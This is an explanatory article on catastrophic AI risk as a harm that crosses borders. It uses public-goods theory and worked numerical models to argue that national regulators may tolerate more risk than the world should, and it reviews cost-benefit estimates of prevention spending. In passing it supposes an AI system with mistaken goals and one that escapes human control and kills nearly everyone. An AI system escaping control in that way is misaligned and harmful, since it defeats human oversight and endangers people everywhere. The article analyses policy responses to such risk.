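# Catastrophic AI risk as harm that crosses borders, and why national regulators may underweight it

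## Public goods and harm that crosses borders

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, very large loss of life or damage. Concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, developed by a small number of organisations in a few countries. Governments regulate those organisations under national law and answer to their own citizens, but a serious accident or misuse could harm people in countries that had no say. Writers on AI governance therefore ask whether a national regulator, acting reasonably for its own public, will accept more risk than the world as a whole should. The reasoning behind that worry comes from economists, who worked out most of it in the mid-twentieth century while trying to explain why people have to pay taxes for things they all want.

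### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the price of treating it, but fishermen downstream lose part of their catch. The factory's owner does not bear that loss, so he pollutes more than he would if he also owned the fishery. If he owned both, he would internalise the harm, meaning he would count it in his decision because he would bear it himself.

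A public good is a benefit that is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same title, gives the lighthouse as the classic case. Its light reaches every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it.

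Many goods have only one of the two properties. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues classify some international examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Satellite networks are non-rival, but their operators can shut users out. Anyone can catch fish in the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate and a low risk of world war have both properties.

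Economists took some time to settle on defining public goods by both non-rivalry and non-excludability. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper, the usual reference for the theory, used non-rivalry alone, meaning that one person's consumption causes "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* used the difficulty of exclusion. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Richard Musgrave with first combining the two, in 1969. Non-rivalry makes a public good valuable because the benefits to all its users add up, while non-excludability makes it hard to fund because those who refuse to pay get it anyway.

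Free-riding is getting a benefit without paying for it. Musgrave described it in a footnote in 1939, when some of his colleagues still regarded free-riders as a "pathological" group. He argued that when many people pay for a service, any one of them can cut his contribution without noticeably changing the supply or provoking the others, but the service shrinks if they all reason this way. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, applies the same reasoning to farmers who would all gain from a tariff. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. People can therefore all know that they share an interest without any of them having a sufficient reason to act on it.

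Removing a harm can be a public good in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of pollution. One person's decision to pollute less makes no noticeable difference, so each person has reason to leave the effort to others. According to the same entry, people need not benefit equally, and those with fair skin gain far more than others from protection against ultraviolet radiation. Cleaner air is also a collective good for a group only if it is worth more to them than it costs.

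A global public good benefits people in all countries, no country can be shut out of it, and one country's use does not leave less for others. Governments can therefore free-ride on each other's efforts to provide it. Analyses usually treat each state as a single, rational and self-interested actor, as *For the Good of the Globe*, a 2024 paper on why states should reduce catastrophic biological risks, does explicitly. Real states contain ministries, parties and industries that want different things, so the results below describe a tendency and cannot predict what any given government will do.

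### Five countries and one safety measure

Suppose a safety measure costs 30 in total and would be worth 10 to each of five equal countries, whoever pays for it. The total benefit is 50, so the measure is worth having, but no country will buy it alone because it would spend 30 to get 10.

The countries could share the cost. The table shows what each would gain or lose if some of them split it equally and the measure went ahead.

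| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | none left |

If all five countries pay, each comes out 4 ahead. If one drops out and the other four carry on, it gains 10 instead. The four have some reason to carry on, since each still gains 2.5. But if a second country left, the remaining three would only break even and might well give up, so a country that thinks its departure would end the project does better to stay. Although all five want the measure, the likely results are a deal among four with one country outside it, or a long wait in which each government hopes to be the one outside.

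### The same result for any number of countries

Most policy choices are matters of degree, such as how much to spend or how strict to make a rule. Suppose *N* identical countries each choose an amount of effort *q*. Each unit of effort is worth *b* to every country, whichever country makes it. Effort costs a country *c*(*q*), and the marginal cost *c*′(*q*), which is the cost of the next unit, rises with *q*.

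A government that counts only its own citizens' benefit goes on adding effort as long as the next unit costs less than it brings the country, and stops where

*c*′(*q*) = *b*.

For the world as a whole, the same unit is worth *b* in each of *N* countries. The best level for everyone together is therefore where

*c*′(*q*) = *N* × *b*.

This is a simple case of the condition Samuelson derived in 1954. Because all users benefit from the same unit, its cost should be compared with the sum of their benefits. The two equations differ by the externality, the (*N* − 1) × *b* in benefits that each unit brings to foreigners and that the national calculation leaves out.

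Take five countries and a benefit of 10 again, and suppose that the first unit of effort costs about 1, the tenth about 10 and so on (formally, *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2). Each government acting alone stops at 10 units, while the best level for the world is 50 units each. Each country's net gain is 450 if all five stop at 10 units and 1,250 if all five reach 50, so a common high standard would make them all better off. But if one country drops back to 10 units while the other four stay at 50, its net gain rises to 2,050 and theirs falls to 850, so each country would like the others to be strict while it does less itself.

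Countries in this model do a fifth of what they should, for sound domestic reasons, so the existence of national rules doesn't show that countries are doing enough. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the benefit stays at home. A country that receives a fraction *s* of the world's benefit does more only until its marginal cost equals *s* times the world's marginal benefit, so a country with half the benefit has a much smaller shortfall than one with a fiftieth.

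Two assumptions may not hold. The first is that each extra unit of effort is worth the same however much others have done. If the early units matter most, one country's effort lowers the value of the next country's, and free-riding gets worse. The second is that countries are selfish. Musgrave himself thought a purely egoistic motive as unrealistic as a purely altruistic one, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, start from the observation that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. But that observation is about individuals, and a finance minister who spends public money on foreigners must answer to voters.

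### Why governments can fix this at home and not between themselves

Within a country, the standard solution is government coercion. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett notes that states collect taxes to pay for public goods and order industries to cut pollution, usually without compensation. If the five countries above were provinces of one federation, the federal government would tax each of them 6 and buy the measure, and no province could opt out.

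Economists have two textbook remedies for externalities, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Externalities and Public Goods* describes a long disagreement over which to prefer. A Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, charges whoever causes a harm an amount equal to the damage to others, so that they take it into account. Coasean bargaining, named after Ronald Coase, lets the parties settle the matter themselves. If rights are clear and negotiating is easy, a factory and the fishermen it harms can strike a deal that leaves both better off. A tax requires a government with authority over the parties, while bargaining requires few enough parties to reach a deal and usually a court to enforce it.

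Barrett points out that no world government can supply a global public good directly or enforce an agreement among countries to supply it. The United Nations Security Council can bind states on matters of peace and security, but each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions, so it cannot bind the most powerful countries against their will. For most purposes, a treaty binds only the states that choose to join. Musgrave described a similar problem within a domestic setting in 1941. He argued that free-riding makes a unanimous vote for a collective good unlikely, and that a community that insisted on unanimity would do nothing.

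Agreements between states must therefore be what Barrett calls self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to keep its word even though no outside authority can compel it. His example of failure is the euro zone, whose members have unusually close ties. Because they share a currency, each can run loose budgets and leave part of the cost to the others. They set up a mechanism to restrain one another, but it broke down when members challenged it in late 2003, because the threat of punishment was not credible.

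Organisations without the power to tax sometimes overcome free-riding through what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has paid. Trade unions have made membership a condition of the job, and farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates that members receive from farm cooperatives. Trade penalties in a treaty can serve the same purpose between countries, as they have in some environmental agreements.

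### Summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods

The algebra above assumed that everyone's effort adds up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can also combine in other ways that matter in practice. How they combine affects how serious free-riding is and what would fix it.

The supply of a summation good is the total of everyone's effort. City air is an everyday example, since each car journey avoided makes it slightly cleaner. Barrett calls these "aggregate effort" goods and gives limiting climate change and protecting the ozone layer as global examples. The good in the example above, with its five-fold shortfall, is also of this type.

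A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. On a low-lying island where each household maintains the stretch of dyke in front of its own house, the sea comes in at the lowest point, so a neighbour's extra metre of height protects nobody. Free-riding has little appeal, because a household that skimps floods itself too. In the notation used earlier, one more unit of protection requires one more unit from all *N* countries and brings *b* to each of them, so the world's best level is *c*′(*q*) = *b*, which is also the level each country would choose if it trusted the others to match it. But if one country expects the rest to do little, its best reply is to do little too, and all of them can get stuck at a low level. Poor countries can also fall short because they lack the means. Barrett's example is polio eradication, which fails if a single country fails, so richer countries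 have a selfish reason to help pay for vaccination elsewhere.

The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest single effort, and the other efforts add nothing. When a house in the street is on fire, one good call to the fire brigade is enough. Barrett's global example is a system to deflect an asteroid. Harrison and Hirshleifer report that theory predicts the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and that their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this. Barrett nevertheless regards best-shot goods as comparatively easy to supply, which is consistent with this finding because one willing country can provide the good even if nearly all the others free-ride. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, another review of Barrett's book, adds that such goods still tend to be undersupplied because leaders would rather see some other capable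 country pay. A lone supplier also stops at *c*′(*q*) = *b*, where marginal cost equals its own benefit, while the best level for the world is where marginal cost equals *N* × *b*.

Barrett's full scheme has two further classes. Coordination covers matters such as common technical standards, where countries mostly need to make the same choice. Mutual restraint covers goods that exist because countries refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons, and it is hard to enforce. The research group AI Impacts (2016), which studies the long-run effects of AI, reproduces the scheme and places the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe among the best-shot goods. It places avoiding a race between governments to build such AI under mutual restraint.

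### Privileged groups

Real countries are not equal, unlike the five in the example. If the measure still costs 30 and its total benefit is still 50, but one large country would gain 34 and the other four only 4 each, the large country will pay for the measure on its own and come out 4 ahead. The other four will get their benefit free. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it alone, whatever the rest do.

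Olson argued that once the member with the greatest demand for a public good has bought as much as it wants for itself, those who want less already have all they would have paid for, so they contribute nothing. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances and international organisations, where the largest members pay more than their share. Barrett likewise lists inequality between countries among the conditions that make global public goods easier to supply. In United Nations peacekeeping, the permanent members of the Security Council have the greatest say over which missions go ahead and pay most of the cost.

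Cooperation is also easier when few parties are involved. Olson observes that if only two firms would gain from a subsidy, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does and notices what the other does, so they have reason to bargain. With a million beneficiaries, each gets a tiny share and has little reason to notice what any other does. A problem that depends on the conduct of three or four governments is therefore more likely to be solved than one that depends on all of them, even if the harm would reach every country.

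A privileged group can still end up with too little of a public good. If the measure can be supplied in varying amounts, the large country in the example stops when the next unit costs 34, which is the benefit it would get from that unit, even though the unit would be worth 50 to the five countries together. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to great powers and AI. They add that great powers acting separately may also provoke one another into a race that undoes part of what each supplies.

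## The case that national regulators underweight catastrophic AI risk

The theory of public goods implies that governments hosting frontier AI developers will accept more catastrophic risk than the world as a whole should, even if they regulate competently.

1. A catastrophe from a frontier AI system could harm people in every country, wherever the developer built it.
2. When a government decides what to permit, it weighs mainly the gains and harms to its own people.
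3. The countries that host developers get a larger share of the gains from frontier AI than of the expected harm.
4. No world authority makes those countries count the harm that falls elsewhere.
5. Therefore even a competent national regulator, free of industry influence, will permit some systems that do the world more expected harm than good.

The claim is stronger than the common complaint that regulators are slow, ill-informed or too close to the companies they oversee, because it implies that a country could fix all those faults and still permit too much risk.

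The first premise has good support as a claim about what could happen. A pandemic engineered with an AI system's help would cross borders like any other, whereas an attack on one country's power grid might do little damage elsewhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, notes that developers often deploy a system far from where they built it. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education across the world, so a fault in one model can affect all the applications that rely on it.

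Critics mostly dispute the next two premises or what follows from them. Some reply that a catastrophe would harm a large country so much that self-interest alone justifies enough caution. Others reply that a government may rightly put its own citizens first.

### Two regulators and one system

Suppose a developer wants to release a new system. Its release would bring the world a gain of *B* and, with probability *p*, cause a catastrophe that does the world harm of *D*, measured in the same units. The expected harm is *p* × *D*. A regulator acting for the whole world would permit the system if the gain is larger than the expected harm, that is, if

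*p* < *B*/*D*.

A national regulator does the same sum for its own country. The country's gain share, *g*, is the fraction of the world's gains that falls to it, and its harm share, *s*, is the fraction of the expected harm. The regulator compares *g* × *B* with *p* × *s* × *D* and permits the system if

*p* < (*g*/*s*) × (*B*/*D*).

The two thresholds differ only by the factor *g*/*s*. If a country gets 40% of the gains and 4% of the harm, its regulator will accept a probability of catastrophe ten times as high as a world regulator would.

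These shares and the dollar amounts below are illustrative. If the system is worth $1 trillion to the world and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the world regulator would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the national regulator at most 10%. The table shows what happens if the true probability is 5%.

| | Gain | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | $0.4 trillion | $0.2 trillion | +$0.2 trillion |
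| Rest of the world | $0.6 trillion | $4.8 trillion | −$4.2 trillion |
| Whole world | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | −$4 trillion |

The host country's regulator correctly calculates that the system brings the country a net gain and approves it. The harm to the rest of the world is 21 times that gain.

Regulators set conditions more often than they approve or refuse outright, but the same factor applies. Suppose a safety test would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, avoiding $1 trillion of expected harm worldwide. A world regulator would require the test if it cost less than that. The host country avoids only $40 billion of the expected harm. If it bears 40% of the test's cost, in line with its share of the gains, it will require the test only if the total cost is below $100 billion. If it bears the whole cost, the limit drops to $40 billion.

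### Countries with other shares

The distortion depends on the gap between the two shares and little on a country's size. The next table holds the gain and harm constant and changes only the shares.

| Gain share | Harm share | Highest probability the country accepts | World's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.25% | 1% |

A country that bears one-fifth of the harm and keeps one-fifth of the gains makes the choice a world regulator would make, because it ignores four-fifths of both. A country with 1% of each would do the same. In the earlier model of effort, a small country always did far too little because it bore the full burden of its own effort. Here, foreigners share the burden of strict regulation because they lose gains too. Harm that crosses borders therefore makes a national regulator too lax only if the host country's share of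 the gains is larger than its share of the harm.

The country in the last row is too strict from the world's point of view. It would refuse a system with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe because its expected harm of $20 billion exceeds its $10 billion benefit, although the world as a whole would gain $0.5 trillion. If some host countries have a larger share of the benefits than of the harm, other countries must have the reverse, since each set of shares adds up to 100%. But the strictness of these other countries does little to offset the hosts' laxity. They can ban a foreign system from their own markets and give up the gains from using it, but they cannot stop the host from building it and remain exposed if the catastrophe spreads.

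Real governments give foreigners some weight, and the result is quite sensitive to how much. If a regulator counts each dollar of foreign gain or harm as a fraction *w* of a domestic one, the factor *g*/*s* becomes

[*g* + *w*(1 − *g*)] / [*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)].

With shares of 40% and 4%, a weight of one-tenth cuts the excess tolerance from tenfold to about 3.4-fold, and a weight of one-quarter cuts it to about twofold. A government can remove most of the distortion without being impartial, but it must count foreign harm in the decision itself.

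### What the formula leaves out

Because the formula adds up gains and harms in the same units, a large enough gain can outweigh any catastrophe. Human extinction strains that assumption. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, proposes a different accounting in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He writes society's welfare as

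*W* = E ∫ e^(−*ρt*) × *u*(*c*ₜ) × *S*ₜ d*t*,

where *c*ₜ is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the wellbeing people get from it, *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future and E means an average over possible outcomes. *S*ₜ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers consumption for some years until the economy recovers, but extinction sets every later term to zero.

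This accounting narrows the gap between the two regulators. If a catastrophe would kill the same proportion of people in every country, a country's harm share is its share of the world's population, and *g*/*s* is its gain per person divided by the world average. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing. A gain ten times as large per person is then worth less than ten times as much to the people who get it, but they face the same risk of death as everyone else. So the host country's tolerance would be less than ten times the world's. Both tolerances could also be very low. Leigh cites a model by Growiec and Prettner in which, under some assumptions, people would prefer never to develop AI that could transform the economy.

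Counting future generations, by contrast, makes *D* far larger. As Leigh points out, people not yet born cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance, so they affect present policy only through the values of those now alive. If their lives count, a regulator answering to the living would permit too much risk even if it governed the whole world. Some philosophers hold that extinction does not harm people who would otherwise have been born, and on their view *D* does not include this loss.

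The formula also treats the probability as known. Insurers and fire services have long records of house fires, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Leigh reports a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer to three questions about human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Published estimates from researchers and industry figures range from zero to well above 10%, so sincere disagreement about the probability can matter more than a tenfold difference in tolerance. Lax rules are therefore weak evidence that a government neglects foreigners, since it may believe the danger is small.

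However, self-interest can bias that belief. In the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one participant recalls that smokers and tobacco company employees were much less likely than others to think smoking was dangerous. If a country's stake in AI biases its estimate of the risk in the same way, it will permit more than the formula predicts.

Finally, the formula covers a single decision, but developers release many systems. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a former research centre at Oxford University, made the general point that disasters unlikely in any one year become more likely over many years. If a regulator approves ten systems that each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. If each carries a 10% risk, the most the regulator would accept in the example, the chance is about 65%.

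### Companies, governments and rivals

Many writers argue that AI companies give too little weight to harm to the rest of society. People often confuse this with the claim that national regulators give too little weight to harm to other countries. The two claims have the same structure but call for different remedies.

Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which companies have less reason to spend on safety when the harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace to its source. Their example is an AI system that lets users create intimate images of people without their consent. The harm falls on the victims and does not appear in the developer's accounts. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly warn that without regulation the benefits of AI as a whole may go to a select few while everyone else bears the risk.

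Suppose the company in the example expects to earn $100 billion from the system, and that a catastrophe would cost its owners the company itself, worth $200 billion. If its managers considered only the owners' money, they would release the system at any risk below 50%. A national regulator that counted all the harm to its own citizens would lower the limit to 10%. Ordinary domestic tools such as licensing and liability law could achieve this large improvement. Lowering the limit from 10% to 1% requires the regulator to count harm abroad, which its voters may not ask it to do. A strict domestic law is therefore evidence that a government has restrained its companies, but not that it gives enough weight to harm abroad.

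International rivalry is a separate reason for weak rules. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if other countries do not follow. The argument from shares of gain and harm applies even without a rival. If one country hosted every frontier developer, it would have nobody to race against, but with 40% of the gains and 4% of the harm it would still accept ten times the risk. Conversely, a country with equal shares could be drawn into a race and permit too much risk.

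Rivalry between countries also affects how a regulator weighs gains against risks. If another country would soon build the same system anyway, a regulator that refuses permission gives up the gains and may remove little of the risk. How much this matters depends on how easily the activity can move abroad.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that self-interested countries neglect global catastrophes predates frontier AI by many years. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined such risks as threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his examples was a superintelligence, an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, whose makers had mistakenly given it the wrong goals. He called reducing these risks a global public good and wanted an institution through which everyone would share the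 cost fairly. He also doubted that national laws would be enough, because banning a destructive technology in most countries might achieve little if a few less scrupulous ones went ahead with it. A treaty could fail too, because holdouts might demand too much in return for joining, even if every country would be better off with all of them in it.

Bostrom concluded that a powerful country or coalition must be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against states that refuse regulation. His example was self-replicating nanotechnology in the hands of "rogue nations" and hate groups. The argument here is that the main problem with AI lies in the powerful countries that host the leading developers, so relying on those countries to police the rest would not solve it. Bostrom also favoured developing superintelligence early because he thought it could help reduce other existential risks.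 If he is right, part of the benefit of AI is a global public good, and a country that bans AI also withholds some of that benefit from foreigners.

The Future of Humanity Institute made the public-good argument in 2017, writing that "individual nations will tend to underinvest" in reducing the risk of disaster. It was discussing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and emerging technologies together. The statement is about spending on protection and does not cover who gains from the dangerous activity.

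Wulfsohn (2016) had already considered the gains from AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, the AI Impacts article that applied Barrett's categories. He assumed that governments, rather than companies, would lead the development of superintelligence. Their leaders might then try to capture its benefits for their own country, or only for their political allies, and the fear of losing out could start a race in which safety came second. In the terms used above, a government that keeps more of the benefits raises its gain share and so its tolerance for risk. Wulfsohn thought a world government could solve the problem but was unlikely to be formed in time, and looked instead to a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

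In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written for Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the actors best placed to regulate AI have the weakest motive to do so, while those with the strongest motive can do the least. This matches the first and last rows of the table of shares, but his explanation is broader than the formula. He blames the shift of power from governments to companies, states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the weakness of global institutions. In his account, a government that regulates too little also exposes its own population to harm and so fails to serve the national interest, whereas the regulator in the formula serves it perfectly.

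In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues described the same asymmetry, in which most risks start in a handful of countries and the consequences reach everyone. They also objected to framing AI safety as a public good. If it is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that could act immediately may find it easier to avoid blame. They added that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own progress, as many saw emissions limits in climate negotiations. The formula partly supports this worry, since a country that receives few of the gains has reason to want a larger share of them as well as less risk. Sharing the gains more widely would also mean that host countries gain less from each release, and so have less reason to accept a high risk.

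Leigh writes that firms and states "capture much of the upside" of frontier technologies and bear only a fraction of the downside. He adds that when a government improves AI oversight, the result may be that nothing dramatic happens, which makes the benefit hard to show to voters. This implies that governments may undervalue prevention even when it would save their own citizens.

By 2026, a version of this concern had appeared in the closest thing the field has to an official scientific assessment. In it, Bengio and colleagues state that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities, companies that relocate to escape strict rules, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards. They do not estimate how much harm national regulators overlook, and they make no policy recommendations.

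They also list the drawbacks of coordination. It limits national sovereignty and leaves countries fewer chances to try different rules and learn from the results. Negotiations can drag on when governments have different priorities and values, and a common framework may fit some countries' cultures, economies and institutions poorly. The formula leaves out these drawbacks. A world regulator with the right threshold but slow procedures and poor information could do worse than a national one that accepts somewhat too much risk. A tenfold difference in tolerance is therefore a reason to look for joint rules, but it doesn't show which ones would be worth having.

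## The case that a large country's self-interest is enough

A large country has so many citizens of its own to lose that its government could ignore foreigners altogether and still have reason to pay for most worthwhile precautions. The most detailed calculation supporting this view is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority, and some want governments to prevent catastrophes mainly for the sake of the vast number of people who might otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject the sacrifices this argument could demand. They try to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more prevention than governments provide, even if future generations count for nothing.

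### What prevention is worth to Americans

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters as causes. They list measures the US government could take over the course of a decade, including prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, diplomacy to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. The items they price total about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion in all.

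They assume that this programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion, so if everyone runs the same risk, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people gives each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to

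0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 expected lives.

To compare lives with costs, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation put the value at $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million each, the 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

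Government analysts also count future benefits for less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley take the highest standard discount rate, 7% a year, and suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The benefit to Americans is about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion.

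These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. If they also use the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20.

Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme, and the paper does not test that part separately. The paper's cautious figures imply that the research would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. A government could be quite sceptical about both the danger and the research and still think a reduction of that size likely.

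### How much to spend on AI risk alone

The economist Charles Jones reached much larger sums by a different route. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least that high, he reasons, a comparable effort might be worthwhile. He then models a population that can either consume its income or spend part of it on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. His approximate formula for the best share of income to spend each year is

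share ≈ *φ* × *δ* × *V* − 1/(*ξ* × *T*).

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, *φ* is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of income. *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's output would eliminate. The first part of the formula is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, and the second part is a deduction that grows as spending becomes less effective.

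In the baseline case, Jones sets *δ* at 1%, *φ* and *ξ* at one-half, *T* at ten years and *V* at about 120. The formula gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of income. It is unreliable for shares that large, partly because people who gave up so much would value their remaining income more. The exact solution is 15.8%, and it falls to 8.3% if the risk is halved to 0.5%. These results leave out future generations.

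Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in another 33.1%. Under the formula, if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, people would pay only 6% of a year's income to remove the removable part. That is less than the 20% deduction, so the best choice is to spend nothing. Spending nothing can also be best if money does little to reduce the danger.

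In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American output at more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly eight times the annual cost of the programme described above, which also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

### Testing the inputs

Shulman and Thornley draw mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. They call the AI estimates the most speculative and note that in an earlier survey, machine learning researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

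In his conference slides on Jones's paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari lists overconfidence and the framing of questions among the biases that may affect such surveys. He also quotes critics who accuse the survey's organisers of writing its questions from the standpoint of people already worried about extinction. However, the dollar figures do not depend directly on the total risk. They require only that the risk is large enough for the programme to remove 0.1 percentage points of it, which is possible if the ten-year risk is 1% but not if it is one in 10,000.

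The cut of 0.1 percentage points has even less evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit everything now known about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but that is a judgement. With the cautious values, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so their assumption has little room for error. With the $11.8 million value and the 3% discount rate, the break-even point drops to about 0.025 percentage points.

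They can also defend the pandemic measures using the record of past pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost. This argument relies on a disaster that has happened, and AI has not caused a comparable one.

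The result also depends on the money value placed on life. Analysts of American health care often use $50,000 per year of life in good health to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost, a figure Shulman and Thornley regard as arbitrary and long out of date. At $100,000 per year of life, the programme's benefit is $412 billion, barely above its cost. At $50,000 the benefit would be about half that, and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

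The assumption that deaths would be spread equally across countries is easier to defend for some catastrophes than for others. If an AI system escaped human control and killed nearly everyone, Americans would die at the same rate as others, and that rate would be higher than the 5/9 (56%) used in the calculation. In a pandemic or a famine, a rich country could buy food and medicine that poorer ones could not. The programme still passes unless an American's chance of dying in the catastrophe is below about 34%. A country that expected to fare better than its neighbours would have a much weaker selfish reason to prevent the disaster.

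Another problem is particular to AI. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring cost money but don't delay anything else of value, whereas Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops. Slower development postpones AI's benefits, which might include longer lives. Jones found in an earlier model that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth running if AI reduces mortality. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reviews that model and gives an alternative condition, which is that people must keep gaining nearly as much wellbeing from each doubling of income as from the last.

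Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. A government that accepted this reasoning and cared only about its own citizens would fund safety research but might oppose a long delay. Self-interest is therefore a stronger reason for spending on safety than for rules that slow AI down.

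### Where national self-interest runs out

Even if all the inputs are right, the result depends on having 330 million citizens. Shulman and Thornley do not work through smaller countries, but their method is simple to apply to them. For a country of 18 million people, about the population of the Netherlands, the same 0.1 percentage point cut in risk saves about 10,000 expected lives. At $7 million each and with the same discounting, that is worth about $36 billion, so the country would not fund a $400 billion programme by itself. A share in proportion to its population, about $22 billion, would be worth paying if the others paid theirs.

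China would probably pass this test too. It has 1.4 billion people and an average income roughly one-sixth of the American level. If the value of a statistical life is also one-sixth of the American figure, the benefit to China is about $460 billion. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, are therefore among the few countries that could justify such a programme alone. In Olson's terms, they make the world a privileged group for this measure.

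Jones's model has a similar cut-off. He treats the population as one decision-maker whose spending is large enough to change the risk. A smaller country that spent the same percentage of its income would reduce the risk less. With his baseline numbers, a country with American incomes but fewer than about 80 million people would do best to spend nothing if it had to act alone.

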